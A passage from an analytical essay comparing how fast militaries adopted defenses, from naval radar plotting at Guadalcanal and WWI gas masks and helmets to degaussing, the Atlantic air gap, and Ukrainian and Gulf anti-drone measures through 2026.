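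Better American training was only one of several reasons for the reversal. Mikawa's lookouts had sighted one cruiser at 18,000 yards, but on a similarly dark night, Japanese lookouts at Cape Saint George saw nothing until the Americans were within 5,000 yards. Burke also knew that a Japanese group was coming and was waiting on its route.

Severini and Biddle argue that results this extreme are unlikely to be chance, but they chose the two battles partly because the results were extreme, which makes the argument less persuasive. They acknowledge that a handful of cases can't settle the general question. The battles fought after Savo and before Cape Saint George provide more evidence. By October 1942 American forces often had SG radar in the right place, and it still did not bring easy victories.

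### Admirals and the SG radar

Heinz (2025), in *SG Radar in the Solomon Islands Campaign*, calls the first attempts to use radar in these battles disappointing. At Cape Esperance, on the night of October 11, Rear Admiral Norman Scott commanded from the heavy cruiser *San Francisco*, which had no SG set. He had ordered his ships to turn off their SC radars because he feared the Japanese could detect the signals, so he depended on voice reports from cruisers with SG. The *Helena*'s operators found the Japanese about 14 miles away, but its captain took about 15 minutes to tell Scott. By then some of Scott's destroyers were out of position, and he could not tell whether the echoes were his own ships.

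The *Helena*'s captain then asked by radio for permission to open fire. Scott answered "Roger", meaning only that he had received the message, and the captain took it as a yes. The surprised Japanese lost two ships. Scott soon ordered a ceasefire for fear of hitting his own destroyers, which gave the Japanese time to recover.

Scott began drilling his ships, but in November the Navy merged his force with Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan's, and Callaghan took command because he was senior by two weeks. *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal* (Young, 2017) criticizes Callaghan for not understanding what radar offered him. Callaghan also chose the *San Francisco* as his flagship, even though several of his ships had better radar. The captains of two of those ships had repeatedly suggested to his staff that he put the ships with the best radar at the front. But the *Fletcher*, a new destroyer with SG radar,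 was last in his line of thirteen ships.

On November 13 the two fleets ran into each other at very close range in the dark. The *San Francisco* accidentally fired on the *Atlanta*, which by Young's account killed Scott, and fire from a Japanese battleship killed Callaghan soon afterwards. The Americans stopped the Japanese from shelling the airfield on Guadalcanal that night, but they had lost control of their formation.

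Young writes that nobody knows why Callaghan arranged his ships this way. Some likely reasons had nothing to do with radar. He had been captain of the *San Francisco* earlier in the year, and a heavy cruiser had more space for an admiral's staff than the destroyers that carried some of the newest sets. If he thought of radar as an extra pair of eyes, he might also have assumed that any ship could pass on what it found. The delay at Cape Esperance had already shown that relaying reports between ships was unreliable.

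Two nights later Rear Admiral Willis Lee did far better in the battleship *Washington*. He understood radar well and had studied Scott's lessons from Cape Esperance, although he had never fought a surface battle. The Japanese quickly put his four destroyers out of action, and his other battleship lost electrical power. Lee followed the Japanese on the radar plot, moved the *Washington* into a good position and wrecked the battleship *Kirishima* in less than ten minutes. An unusually expert admiral could therefore win with the existing equipment, but the Navy did not have enough officers with Lee's expertise for every ship.

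Even clear information was not always enough. At Tassafaronga on November 30, Rear Admiral Carleton Wright had five cruisers, six destroyers and a prepared plan, with the ships carrying the better radars in front. His radar operators detected eight Japanese destroyers before the Japanese saw his ships. Wright hesitated before letting his destroyers fire their torpedoes. When his cruisers opened fire, their gun flashes showed the Japanese where to aim. Japanese torpedoes sank one cruiser and badly damaged three others, while the Americans sank one destroyer. Wright did not know how far those torpedoes could travel, and he could not have learned this from radar, however skillfully he used it.

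### How the combat information center worked

American ships had plenty of information in these battles, but according to Hone (2017), in *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works*, it all went to the captain or the admiral, who had to combine it in his head while fighting the ship. Under fire, many stopped trying and relied on what they could see for themselves.

The crew of the *Fletcher* had found a partial solution by the battle of November 13. The executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the screens and told the captain and the weapons officers only what they needed to know. The *Fletcher* came through the battle undamaged, but it was lucky, and one ship's survival is weak evidence that the method worked.

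That same month Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered every ship to set up a combat information center. He explained what the center had to do but not how to do it, so crews tried different arrangements and copied the ones that worked. Nimitz and his destroyer commander, Rear Admiral Mahlon Tisdale, brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to turn his improvised method into a procedure that others could learn.

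In the center, a radar operator called out an echo's distance and direction, and a plotter marked its position on a chart. A machine called a dead reckoning tracer moved a marker across the plotting table to show the ship's own position, so the plotter could separate the ship's movement from the target's. Repeated marks for an island stayed in the same place, while those for a moving ship formed a trail. A contact that moved 3,000 yards in three minutes was traveling at about 30 knots and was probably a warship. Plotting solved part of the problem that had defeated the *Blue*'s crew, who had to recognize moving ships among the echoes from land.

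An experienced officer called the evaluator then compared the trail with lookouts' reports and the known positions of friendly ships. If the contact was an enemy, the evaluator told the captain where it was heading and suggested a course of action, while others in the room directed the guns and torpedoes to the target. They also told lookouts and radar operators where to search next and radioed what they knew to other ships. The captain no longer had to interpret every echo and could concentrate on deciding what to do.

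This took many people. In the early days, according to *CIC*, the Navy's magazine on the subject, one officer stood over the radar and scribbled on a board propped on his knee. Its November 1945 issue describes 27 people in the center of a model light cruiser. Few were career sailors. The officers in the center of the carrier *Wasp* at one time included a college professor, a forestry graduate student, a lawyer and a meat salesman. They knew the equipment well but not naval tactics. On most battleships, cruisers and destroyers, the executive officer therefore had to act as evaluator, which the magazine called a stopgap.

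### How long the center took to spread

American officers had British examples to copy before Savo. The Dowding system had proved effective in 1940, and according to Naval Gazing, tactical plotting gave the British the confidence to fight at night at Cape Matapan in March 1941, where they surprised and sank Italian cruisers. The US Navy ordered combat information centers 20 months after Matapan and three months after its own defeat at Savo.

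Training the crews took longer than making the decision. In August 1943, at Vella Gulf, Commander Frederick Moosbrugger used Burke's destroyer tactics for the first time and won clearly. By November all of Burke's ships had working centers, and Wylie was running a school in the combat zone for captains and crews. After Cape Saint George, Burke reported that the battle "was conducted better than most drills". His squadron took about a year from Nimitz's order to reach that standard.

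The rest of the fleet adopted the center gradually. Shipyards built it into new ships, but according to ETHW's *The Gilbert and Marshall Islands*, older ships got a purpose-built space away from the bridge only when they came in for overhaul. The Navy standardized the plotting tables only late in the war. In tests after the war, even a well-trained center could handle only about twelve air raids an hour. Off Okinawa in 1945, the Japanese overwhelmed some centers by sending many small groups of suicide aircraft.

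After Savo, officers in the Solomons almost certainly knew that Japanese warships could kill them at night. Fear and defeat probably helped the Navy make the decision in only three months. But it could not train crews as quickly, and it fought four more major night battles off Guadalcanal before most of its ships had functioning centers.

### Secrecy, training, doctrine, equipment and distrust

Secrecy made it harder to learn from Savo. Severini and Biddle, in *The Importance of the Battle of Savo Island* (2026), note that the Navy kept a board of inquiry's 1943 report classified for years. Young adds that the Navy was embarrassed by the defeat and had no established way of passing on such lessons. But secrecy explains only part of the problem, because Callaghan's staff had advice about radar from captains in his own force, and Lee had managed to read Scott's account. Ignorance of the enemy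 did more damage. When Japanese surface ships torpedoed Dutch cruisers at night in the Java Sea in February 1942, early reports wrongly blamed mines or submarines, so American officers did not learn how well the Japanese fought in the dark.

Equipment limits matter most for Savo. Better radar on the pickets would have made the Japanese easier to find. Early radars were too heavy and hot for the plotting spaces, and the Navy did not yet have repeaters, the extra screens that show the radar picture in another room. These limits eased quickly. By October Scott had SG radars in his force, and by November Callaghan had several, so equipment alone can't explain what happened to them.

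Navy planners had expected battleships to decide the war in daylight. Military Strategy Magazine points out that the Navy had no operational radar before 1940, and therefore no rules for using it, even in war games. In night exercises, American destroyers charged a line of target ships carrying flashing lights to imitate gunfire, which was safer than maneuvering among dark ships. The Japanese practiced complicated night maneuvers even in typhoons and accepted the resulting collisions. American planners can hardly be blamed for having no radar doctrine before they had radar, but they could have held more realistic night exercises.

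The Navy also expected each American commander to write his own battle instructions. Hone defends this freedom because it let admirals try several methods at once and quickly find out which worked. But ships that had never trained together could not learn a new plan in an afternoon, and a Navy report from the time said of throwing forces together, "We are paying heavily for this." In June 1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common manual, PAC-10, so that ships could join a new force without long instructions. *Cape Esperance*, an article on Scott's battle, argues, however, that commanders kept copying Scott's formation without questioning it until the third quarter of 1943, and that this contributed to the loss of more than a dozen ships. Hone's account fits the combat information center better than it fits these formations. Nimitz could see from many reports that captains were overwhelmed, whereas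 Scott's victory made a flawed formation look successful.

Lack of training probably caused more of the delay than any other factor. The *Blue*'s crew knew how to find aircraft but had little practice finding ships, and most captains had never fought a battle from a radar plot. This was partly inertia from before the war and partly because the Navy had too few ships in the Solomons to take many out of action for practice. Burke showed how much a squadron could gain when its captains had time to meet and rehearse.

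Distrust was partly a result of that inexperience. At Savo the captain of the *Astoria* stopped his gunners from returning fire because he feared they were shooting at friends, and he would not rely on radar to check. His caution was understandable, since the operators' reports were often ambiguous and the *Bagley* was torpedoing the *Canberra*, a friendly ship, nearby. Crutchley, the force's commander, made the opposite mistake of trusting radar too much when he planned. He expected his two pickets to detect any approaching ship at their radar's maximum range, and he spread his cruisers out partly because he was counting on that warning. More enthusiasm for radar would have corrected only the captain's mistake.

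## Other defenses adopted quickly and slowly in war

Armed forces adopted some less famous defenses quickly, including gas masks in 1915 and protection against magnetic mines in 1939 and 1940. Steel helmets took one to two years or more, depending on the army, and the Allies did not provide air cover across the whole North Atlantic until May 1943. Since 2022, armed forces have adopted some defenses against drones quickly and others slowly.

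### Gas masks after Ypres

On April 22, 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium released chlorine gas upwind of the Allied trenches. In the panic that followed, they took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. According to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*, the British had heard from prisoners that the German army was experimenting with gas and knew that some German units had respirators, but British intelligence did not follow this up.

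The army responded to the attack itself within a day. On April 23 its headquarters in France advised that the gas was probably chlorine and that soldiers could breathe through their cotton field dressings, dampened with bicarbonate of soda. When the Germans released gas again on April 24, Canadian troops held cloths soaked in water or urine over their faces, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*. The Germans gained only a little ground that day, and four more gas attacks in May did not drive the Allies out of Ypres.

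Volunteers made the first masks and shipped them to the front, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* (2014). On May 3 the army issued 30,000 gauze-wrapped cotton pads, enough for only a small part of its force. The early pads were poor. In a test described by the National Archives, the gas incapacitated men wearing one type within five minutes, but the medical service wanted at least twenty minutes of protection.

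The next version, the Black Veil Respirator, had a long cloth to tie the pad in place and used better chemicals. Sodium thiosulphate, which photographers called hypo, turned the chlorine into harmless salts. Sodium carbonate neutralized the acid this produced, and glycerol kept the cotton moist. Captain Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, then designed the Hypo Helmet, a chemical-soaked flannel bag that a soldier pulled over his head and tucked into his tunic. According to Legion Magazine, British and Canadian soldiers had these hoods by June 6, about six weeks after the first attack.

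The hood was fragile, and the army kept looking for something better. It introduced the small box respirator in April 1916 and made it standard by January 1917, according to History Learning's *Gas masks in World War One*. For protection against chlorine, six weeks is a fairer measure of the delay than the roughly 20 months it took to make this mask standard. By then the Germans were using other gases too, so the army was partly answering a new threat.

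### Degaussing ships

Most naval mines in 1939 floated on a cable and exploded when a ship struck them. Magnetic mines lay on the seabed, out of reach of ordinary minesweeping gear, which cut mooring cables. According to FAS's *Degaussing*, a steel ship acts like a huge magnet and distorts the earth's magnetic field as it passes. The mines exploded when they detected this distortion.

The Royal Navy already knew about magnetic mines. They had seen some use in 1918, and Britain had a new one in service in 1939, according to Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines*. That August the navy was testing magnetic sweeps in the Solent, off the south coast, although Vernon Link notes that funding for a special mine-destroying ship had been cut from that year's naval budget. The navy also needed to find an intact German mine to learn what magnetic change would set it off.

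In late November a German aircraft dropped a mine in shallow water near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. The National Library of New Zealand's *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, a newspaper account from August 1940, dates the drop to November 22, while the Australian War Memorial gives November 23. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry and a team from HMS *Vernon*, the navy's mine and torpedo school, disarmed the mine at low tide. The physicist Albert Wood and two assistants then took its fuse apart.

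Charles Goodeve, a navy scientist, realized that electric coils running through a ship could produce a magnetic field opposite to the ship's own, according to IEEE-USA InSight. If the crew sets the current correctly, the two fields nearly cancel and the mine does not explode. The method became known as degaussing, after the gauss, a unit of magnetism. The navy also tried sweeping mined waters with strongly magnetic gear to set the mines off harmlessly.

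The degaussing system took about three months to perfect, according to *"D.G." Fitting*, a report in New Zealand's Evening Post on March 9, 1940. Installing it took between one and twenty days, depending on the ship, and experts thought that under pressure they could finish any ship in four. The equipment was very cheap compared with the ship, and the newspaper expected that all British ships would eventually have it. Press reports that spring, such as one in Papers Past, linked degaussing with the secret Atlantic crossing of the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, and by August the work had reached New Zealand. The newspapers did not say how many ships had the coils, so the share of ships fitted by any given month is uncertain.

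The navy adopted the coils in three months, one of the fastest adoptions of the war, but only because of earlier research and a German pilot's poor aim. It would be unfair to count from 1918, which would make the delay more than twenty years, because the navy could not design coils against the settings of a mine it had never seen. However, it lacked a mine-destroying ship because of peacetime cost-cutting, which it could have avoided.

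### Steel helmets in three armies

Soldiers went to war in 1914 in cloth or leather headgear. In the trenches, the head was usually the most exposed part of the body, and shrapnel and shell fragments caused many severe head wounds. Thin steel could stop many of the slower fragments, although it would not reliably stop a rifle bullet.

France acted first, and between December 1914 and February 1915 its factories made 700,000 steel skullcaps for soldiers to wear under their caps. The army issued only 200,000 of them, according to Adept's *The Rise and Fall of the 20th Century Steel Helmet*. If those figures are right, a shortage of skullcaps was not the main reason so many men went without one. In April 1915 General Joseph Joffre, the commander in chief, ordered August-Louis Adrian to develop something better. Adrian adapted the Paris fire brigade's helmet, and by the end of the year five factories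 had supplied more than three million of the new helmets, according to The National Interest's *The First Modern Steel Combat Helmet*. Scientific American reported on January 1, 1916, that the helmet was saving lives in the trenches.

The British War Office examined the French design and judged it too complex to distribute quickly, according to the National Army Museum. This is consistent with its choice of a simpler, one-piece helmet designed by John Brodie. It approved the Brodie for issue from October 1915, according to HistoryNet, and most soldiers who got one received it in 1916 or later.

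In Germany, Friedrich Schwerd, a professor at Hanover's technical institute, studied head wounds early in 1915 and recommended a steel helmet. The army ordered him to develop one in mid-1915, tested it in November and adopted it on January 1, 1916. Stormtroopers wore it at Verdun soon afterwards. One army group in the south had already made its own cloth-and-leather caps with a steel plate over the forehead.

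Accounts disagree about how fast the German helmet spread. Weapons and Warfare describes it as widespread among front-line troops in the west by mid-1916. 1914-1918-online's *Steel Helmet* dates general issue to the end of 1916 on the Western Front and mid-1917 on the Eastern Front. According to Alexander and Sons Restorations' *A Short History of the German Steel Helmet of the Great War*, General Erich Ludendorff announced in a telegram of January 22, 1917, that all German troops were to have one. This fits better with the later dates.

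The German helmet was more expensive to make than the Brodie because its harder alloy had to be shaped with heated dies, according to HistoryNet. Waiting for a better helmet can lead to more deaths. Suppose one helmet prevents 50 percent of fatal head wounds and is ready now, and another prevents 60 percent but takes six months longer. If the danger stays constant, the better helmet must be used for 30 months to make up for the deaths the first would have prevented during the wait. An army with enough steel and factories for both could avoid the choice by issuing the first helmet and replacing it later.

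### Aircraft for the mid-Atlantic

By late 1941 Allied aircraft could protect convoys near Britain, Iceland and Canada, but not in the middle of the North Atlantic. Goette (2005), in *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"*, describes a gap in air cover about 300 miles wide and 600 miles from north to south. British officials recognized the problem that autumn, but the Allies did not close the gap until the spring of 1943.

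An aircraft could protect a convoy without sinking any submarines. Submarines were fast only on the surface, where they could run their diesel engines. A crew that dived to escape an aircraft had to use slower electric motors and usually lost contact with the convoy. In early September 1942 a single Liberator, a four-engine American-built bomber, forced at least eight submarines around one convoy to dive, and the convoy lost no ships while the aircraft was there. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that he was "gravely concerned" that such cover might spread across the Atlantic.

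A standard Liberator of 1942 could not fly far enough to do this. To convert one to very long range, mechanics removed about 2,000 pounds of guns and other equipment and added two fuel tanks, which raised its range from about 1,700 miles to 2,400 or more. Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that protected shipping, had nine converted Liberators of an earlier model in service in September 1941 and ten by the following February.

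For most of 1942 the Admiralty and Coastal Command asked for more long-range aircraft and received few. In February the Admiralty requested nine squadrons of American bombers, and the Air Staff refused. In April ministers gave Coastal Command eight of the RAF's next 22 Liberators. In May Churchill turned down a request to borrow two squadrons, saying he could not "further deplete Bomber Command". Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, regarded Coastal Command as "merely an obstacle to victory". As late as October 24 Churchill wrote that bombing Germany should come first in the air effort.

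Submarines sank 94 ships in October, many of them in the gap. After seeing the figures, Churchill formed a cabinet committee that could overrule any ministry. At its first meeting, on November 4, the head of Coastal Command, Air Chief Marshal Philip Joubert, estimated that 40 very-long-range Liberators could close the gap. Submarines were attacking convoy SC 107 at the time and sank 15 of its 44 ships. When Coastal Command's Liberators reached the convoy the next day, Dönitz broke off the attack. By November 18 the committee had given protecting shipping priority over bombing and ordered the conversion of 33 Liberators.

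The committee decided in two weeks, but carrying out the decision took six months. A company at Prestwick in Scotland was supposed to convert three aircraft a week. By February 5, 1943, only two of the 33 were in operation, and converting them had taken 53 and 25 days. The company was busy with other orders, and the Texas factory had built the tail turrets so badly that mechanics had to remove and reinstall them. The Allies lost 97 ships in the first twenty days of March. At the end of that month, Coastal Command had 34 very-long-range aircraft, 20 of them fit to fly.

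By mid-May the British and Canadians had 41 of the aircraft, almost exactly Joubert's number. The Allies destroyed 41 submarines that month, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the mid-ocean convoy routes. Small aircraft carriers, extra escort groups and broken German codes also contributed.

Goette mainly blames Churchill and the Air Ministry for preferring the bombing of Germany. *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay* (Bell, 2024) rejects that explanation because the Liberators that eventually closed the gap were not bombing Germany in 1942. The Air Ministry thought them unsuitable for night raids there because their exhaust flames made them easy for enemy fighters to find (Bell, 2016, *Did Churchill Prolong the Battle of the Atlantic?*). Most already belonged to Coastal Command, which was using them to hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay, off the French coast.

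Coastal Command received 32 Liberators between July and September 1942 and converted none of them to very long range. On September 1, Canadian officers met the British at the Admiralty, and they agreed to try to extend the range of Coastal Command's existing Liberators. The British did not pursue the idea for two months. Joubert had already rejected converting the aircraft and was counting on small aircraft carriers instead. When the plan reached Churchill in November, he supported it.

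Bell has the better argument about these aircraft. Coastal Command itself had assigned suitable Liberators to less useful work, which is a sign of inertia. Like the navies that were slow to adopt convoys in 1917 and 1942, it preferred hunting submarines to escorting convoys. But the priority given to bombing probably contributed too, because a command short of every kind of long-range aircraft could less easily spare some for weeks of modification.

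Other obstacles delayed air cover from the western side of the Atlantic. A Canadian air officer had proposed using Liberators from Newfoundland in July 1941, but the British doubted the Canadians' efficiency and wanted to keep their own scarce aircraft. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army's air forces, wanted to keep heavy bombers for bombing. Admiral King had sent most of the US Navy's Liberators to the Pacific, and Arnold suspected that King would neglect the Atlantic if the Army gave up more of them. President Roosevelt rebuked both services in mid-March 1943, and the first very-long-range American Liberators began flying over the North Atlantic in April. A Canadian squadron with British-allotted aircraft flew its first mission on May 10.

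If the British had ordered the conversions eleven weeks earlier, on September 1, and the work had gone just as slowly, they might have closed their side of the gap around the start of March, before most of that month's losses. Roskill thought that meeting the Admiralty's requests promptly could have won the Battle of the Atlantic as much as six months sooner, and Bell thinks that is about right.

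### Ukraine's defenses against drones

In 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that flies low and explodes on its target. Radar often misses low-flying drones, but the Shahed is loud and slow, so Ukrainian engineers built a network of microphones called Sky Fortress and began installing it that winter, according to Petrov in *Ukraine conflict*. Each sensor contains an ordinary Android phone that listens constantly and reports over the mobile network.

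Ukraine used a network of microphones to track Russian drones. Two engineers developed the system in a garage by putting a microphone and a phone on a six-foot pole, according to General James Hecker, the commander of US air forces in Europe, in Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). By July 2024 the network had about 9,500 sensors. A central computer combined their reports, much as British staff had done with radar reports in 1940, and sent each drone's route to tablets carried by mobile gun crews.

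These sensors cost $400 to $1,000 each, according to *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's assistance command for Ukraine. The paper puts the cost of 9,500 sensors at under $5 million, roughly the price of one Patriot missile. It estimates that full national coverage needs about 12,500, so the network was about three-quarters complete in mid-2024. The network now has roughly 14,000. The paper also repeats a claim that the system helped stop 80 of 84 drones in one attack, but it relies on press reports, and a single attack is weak evidence of average performance. NATO has since agreed to fund 15,000 newer sensors, an engineer at the company told UNITED24 Media.

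Both armies have also hung nets over roads near the front to catch small drones before they reach vehicles. Nets are cheap and need almost no training, but they cannot stop a Shahed.

Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones in the air, took longer to develop. Ukraine proved them in combat in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Interceptor missions rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

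Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues criticize Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. The leaders had at least one visible warning in early March, when the United Arab Emirates recovered wreckage of the jet-powered Shahed-238 after Iranian attacks. By October, air defenses were stopping large numbers of the new drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 Shahed-238s among the targets intercepted that month.

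Ukraine's General Staff said that in one week in late November it had shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91 percent of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jets and 70 other drones got through. Those figures imply that jets were about three-fifths of the drones launched but almost four-fifths of those that got through. On December 6 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said 80 percent of the jets were being shot down and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Even these figures, which come from the Ukrainian military during a war, show that a quickly adopted defense can lose much of its value within two months.

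### Russia's unsheltered bombers

Ukrainian drones damaged at least two Tu-95MS strategic bombers at the Engels air base in 2022. Russian military leaders began talking about aircraft shelters that year, but they had built none for the bombers when Ukrainian drones attacked in June 2025, according to *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025). Defense Minister Andrei Belousov had publicly promised shelters in July 2024. A few days before the June attack, he saw a model of a fabric hangar for another bomber, but the hangar was partly open and would not have kept drones out.

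The air force did move some bombers to distant bases in Siberia and the Arctic, which was a sensible defense against drones flying from Ukraine. But on June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones that cost less than $1,000 each from trucks inside Russia. The Insider reports that the bombers had little protection besides car tires laid across their fuselages.

The losses are still disputed. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 confirmed destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 affected in drone footage. Starchak counts at least seven Tu-95MS bombers among the losses. Russia no longer makes these bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives an uncertain estimate that Russia had about 52 in service.

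Starchak attributes the lack of shelters mainly to an outdated assumption that nobody would attack nuclear bombers for fear of nuclear retaliation. Officers also worried that hangars would slow takeoffs and tie the bombers to a few bases, and the defense industry was slow to produce anything new. Concrete shelters would also have been difficult to build, because a Tu-95 has a wingspan of about 50 meters. But the drones were small, and strong mesh over a light frame might have stopped some of them. Russia had two and a half years to try that on a few aircraft.

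Russia has built concrete shelters at other bases. Satellite images from summer 2025 showed them at Khalino, near Ukraine, and Saky, in occupied Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press, in *ISW*. Neither was among the four bases Ukraine struck on June 1. The images of Khalino date from June 27, less than four weeks after that raid, so some of the work had probably begun before it.

### The Gulf in March 2026

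The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired back at countries around the Persian Gulf. By March 6 it had launched at least 380 missiles and over 1,480 drones at five Arab states, where at least 13 people had died, according to an Associated Press count in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The low death toll suggests that Gulf air defenses stopped many of the missiles and drones, but the count does not separate interceptions from misses. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that the United Arab Emirates displayed wreckage that included the Shahed-136. Ukraine had been fighting that drone for more than three years.

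On March 1 a drone killed six American soldiers at an operations center in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. In CBS News' *Military questioned use of makeshift office space in Kuwait*, three US military officials said the center was a large trailer. Concrete walls surrounded it but could not protect it from above. Two of the officials said that the port had no American system for shooting down drones and that requests for more equipment had gone unanswered. Kuwaiti interceptors were nearby, but the officials did not know whether anyone had used them.

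The Pentagon disputed this account. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the center a secure facility with six-foot walls and said the military had taken "every possible measure" to protect its troops. In April several survivors contradicted the Pentagon. One put the fortification "in the none category", according to the Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026).

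The Army's investigation became public on December 2. It concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, although radar had not detected the drone (Times Republican, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026). The report is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted (CBS News, *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). It neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline (ABC News, *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame*, 2026). A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent inquiry (Inquisitr, *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6*, 2026).

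The public evidence does not show whether the port lacked defenses because the Army had none to spare or because nobody sent them. Not knowing about useful defenses is a weak excuse, since Hecker had publicly praised Ukraine's sensors twenty months earlier. Those sensors might not have helped much, however, because they track drones over land, and drones from Iran can approach Kuwait over the sea. A cheaper defense was to move troops out of the building. Officials told CBS News that, before the attack, people on the ground had discussed whether to stop using it because it put so many troops in a place they could not defend.

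### Comparing the dates

Several of these dates are approximate, and the last column depends on what counts as good evidence.

| Defense | Good evidence | Decision | First use | General use | Evidence to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gas masks | April 22, 1915 | April 23 | April 24, wet cloths | Early June, hoods | 6 weeks |
| Degaussing | Late November 1939 | Winter 1939–40 | By March 1940 | During 1940 | Probably under a year |
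| French helmets | Winter 1914–15, skullcaps | April 1915 | Mid-1915 | End of 1915 | About a year |
| British helmets | Winter 1914–15, French skullcaps | October 1915 | From October 1915 | During 1916 | 1 to 2 years |
| German helmets | Early 1915, study of wounds | Mid-1915 to develop, January 1916 to adopt | Early 1916 | End of 1916 in the west, mid-1917 in the east | About 2 years or more |
| Mid-Atlantic aircraft | Late 1941 | November 18, 1942 | September 1941, one squadron | May 1943 | About 18 months |
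| Ukraine's acoustic sensors | Winter 2022–23 | Same winter | Same winter | About three-quarters coverage by July 2024 | About 18 months |
| Ukraine's interceptor drones | 2025 | 2025–26 | 2025 | Spring 2026 | About a year |
| Russian bomber shelters | 2022 | Promised July 2024 | None by June 2025 | None by June 2025 | More than 2 years, unfinished |
| US drone defenses at Port Shuaiba | By July 2024 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | At least 20 months if officials are right |

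Closing the air gap took as long as fielding Ukraine's sensors, but for different reasons. Ukrainian engineers started at once and spent the time building thousands of sensors. The Allies spent about a year deciding to convert a few dozen aircraft, most of which they already had by the end of that year.

### What separated fast from slow

Five cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one, because anyone who picks cases after learning how they turned out can usually find a rule that fits. Five yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 32 ways, so five cases leave most combinations untested. Splitting the helmet case by army and the drone case by country adds rows to the table but hardly any independent evidence.

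The most obvious possible explanation for quick adoption is a visible cause of harm, but this was not always enough. The British had ignored reports of gas before they saw it at Ypres, where nobody could doubt that it was dangerous. The mine at Shoeburyness similarly turned a general worry into a specific engineering problem. But defenses were still adopted slowly when army doctors saw head wounds throughout the winter of 1914, and when Russian commanders saw damaged bombers at Engels.

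Low cost seems to matter less to the speed of adoption than one might expect. Cotton pads, degaussing cables and acoustic sensors were cheap and were adopted quickly, but helmets were also cheap and were adopted slowly. Forty Liberators were a tiny share of the more than 19,000 that American factories eventually built. A mesh hangar would have cost very little compared with a bomber that Russia can no longer make.

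Competing uses for the same resource explain more of the difference in how quickly defenses were adopted. Hardly anyone at the front had a better use for cotton dressings, while three services in two countries wanted Liberators for other purposes. Even then, the competition was often about preference rather than need. Coastal Command, for example, could have converted its own aircraft without taking any from Bomber Command.

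Having a single responsible authority helped with degaussing, because the Admiralty controlled the mine school and the research, and its wartime powers extended to merchant ships. The clearest case without such an authority was the air gap. The services argued about it for most of a year, until a committee that could overrule every British ministry settled the dispute in two weeks, although it had no power over Arnold or King. But Russia's defense minister presumably had enough authority to order shelters, and none appeared, while Ukraine's sensors began outside the military. Authority may matter mainly when someone has to take a resource from someone else.

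The pattern that best fits these cases is that services were quicker to adopt defenses that let them keep fighting in the way they preferred. Soldiers in gas masks could still hold their trenches, and degaussed ships sailed as before. Airmen had to give up hunting and bombing to escort convoys, and Russian officers had to accept slower takeoffs to use shelters. Ukraine's gun crews could use the sensors without changing much about how they fought. Helmets are an exception because they barely changed trench fighting but still took a year or more to adopt. Once the armies had chosen their designs, manufacturing accounted for much of the delay.

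Quick adopters also tended to start with something crude. The first gas pads barely worked, and the first acoustic sensor was a phone on a pole, but both gave people something to use while they improved it. Coastal Command, by contrast, already owned Liberators that could have served as a similar stopgap, but did not convert them until the cabinet intervened. Starting with a crude defense is risky, because a soldier who trusts a pad that fails after five minutes may stay where he should run.

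The size of the danger does not explain well why some defenses were adopted faster than others. Churchill later wrote that the submarine threat was the only thing that ever really frightened him during the war, yet closing the air gap took about eighteen months. Chlorine at Ypres threatened one stretch of the front, but the British army had hoods for its soldiers in six weeks.

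## Whether threat speeds organizations up or makes them rigid

If the size of the danger does not predict how quickly armed forces adopt a defense, danger may matter less than people assume. Or it may have two opposite effects: a threatened organization may find ships and money quickly but consider fewer ways to use them. Political scientists have mostly studied how foreign threats change armed forces over years, while psychologists and management researchers have studied how people, teams and companies behave when they might lose something important.

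### Reasons to expect speed

The best-known argument that danger speeds up change is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen expected armed forces to change little if left alone, because change upsets careers and routines, but to change after a defeat or when civilian leaders who feared a war intervened. British air defense was his main success story. The RAF's leaders preferred bombers, but ministers who feared a German air attack pushed them to build more fighters.

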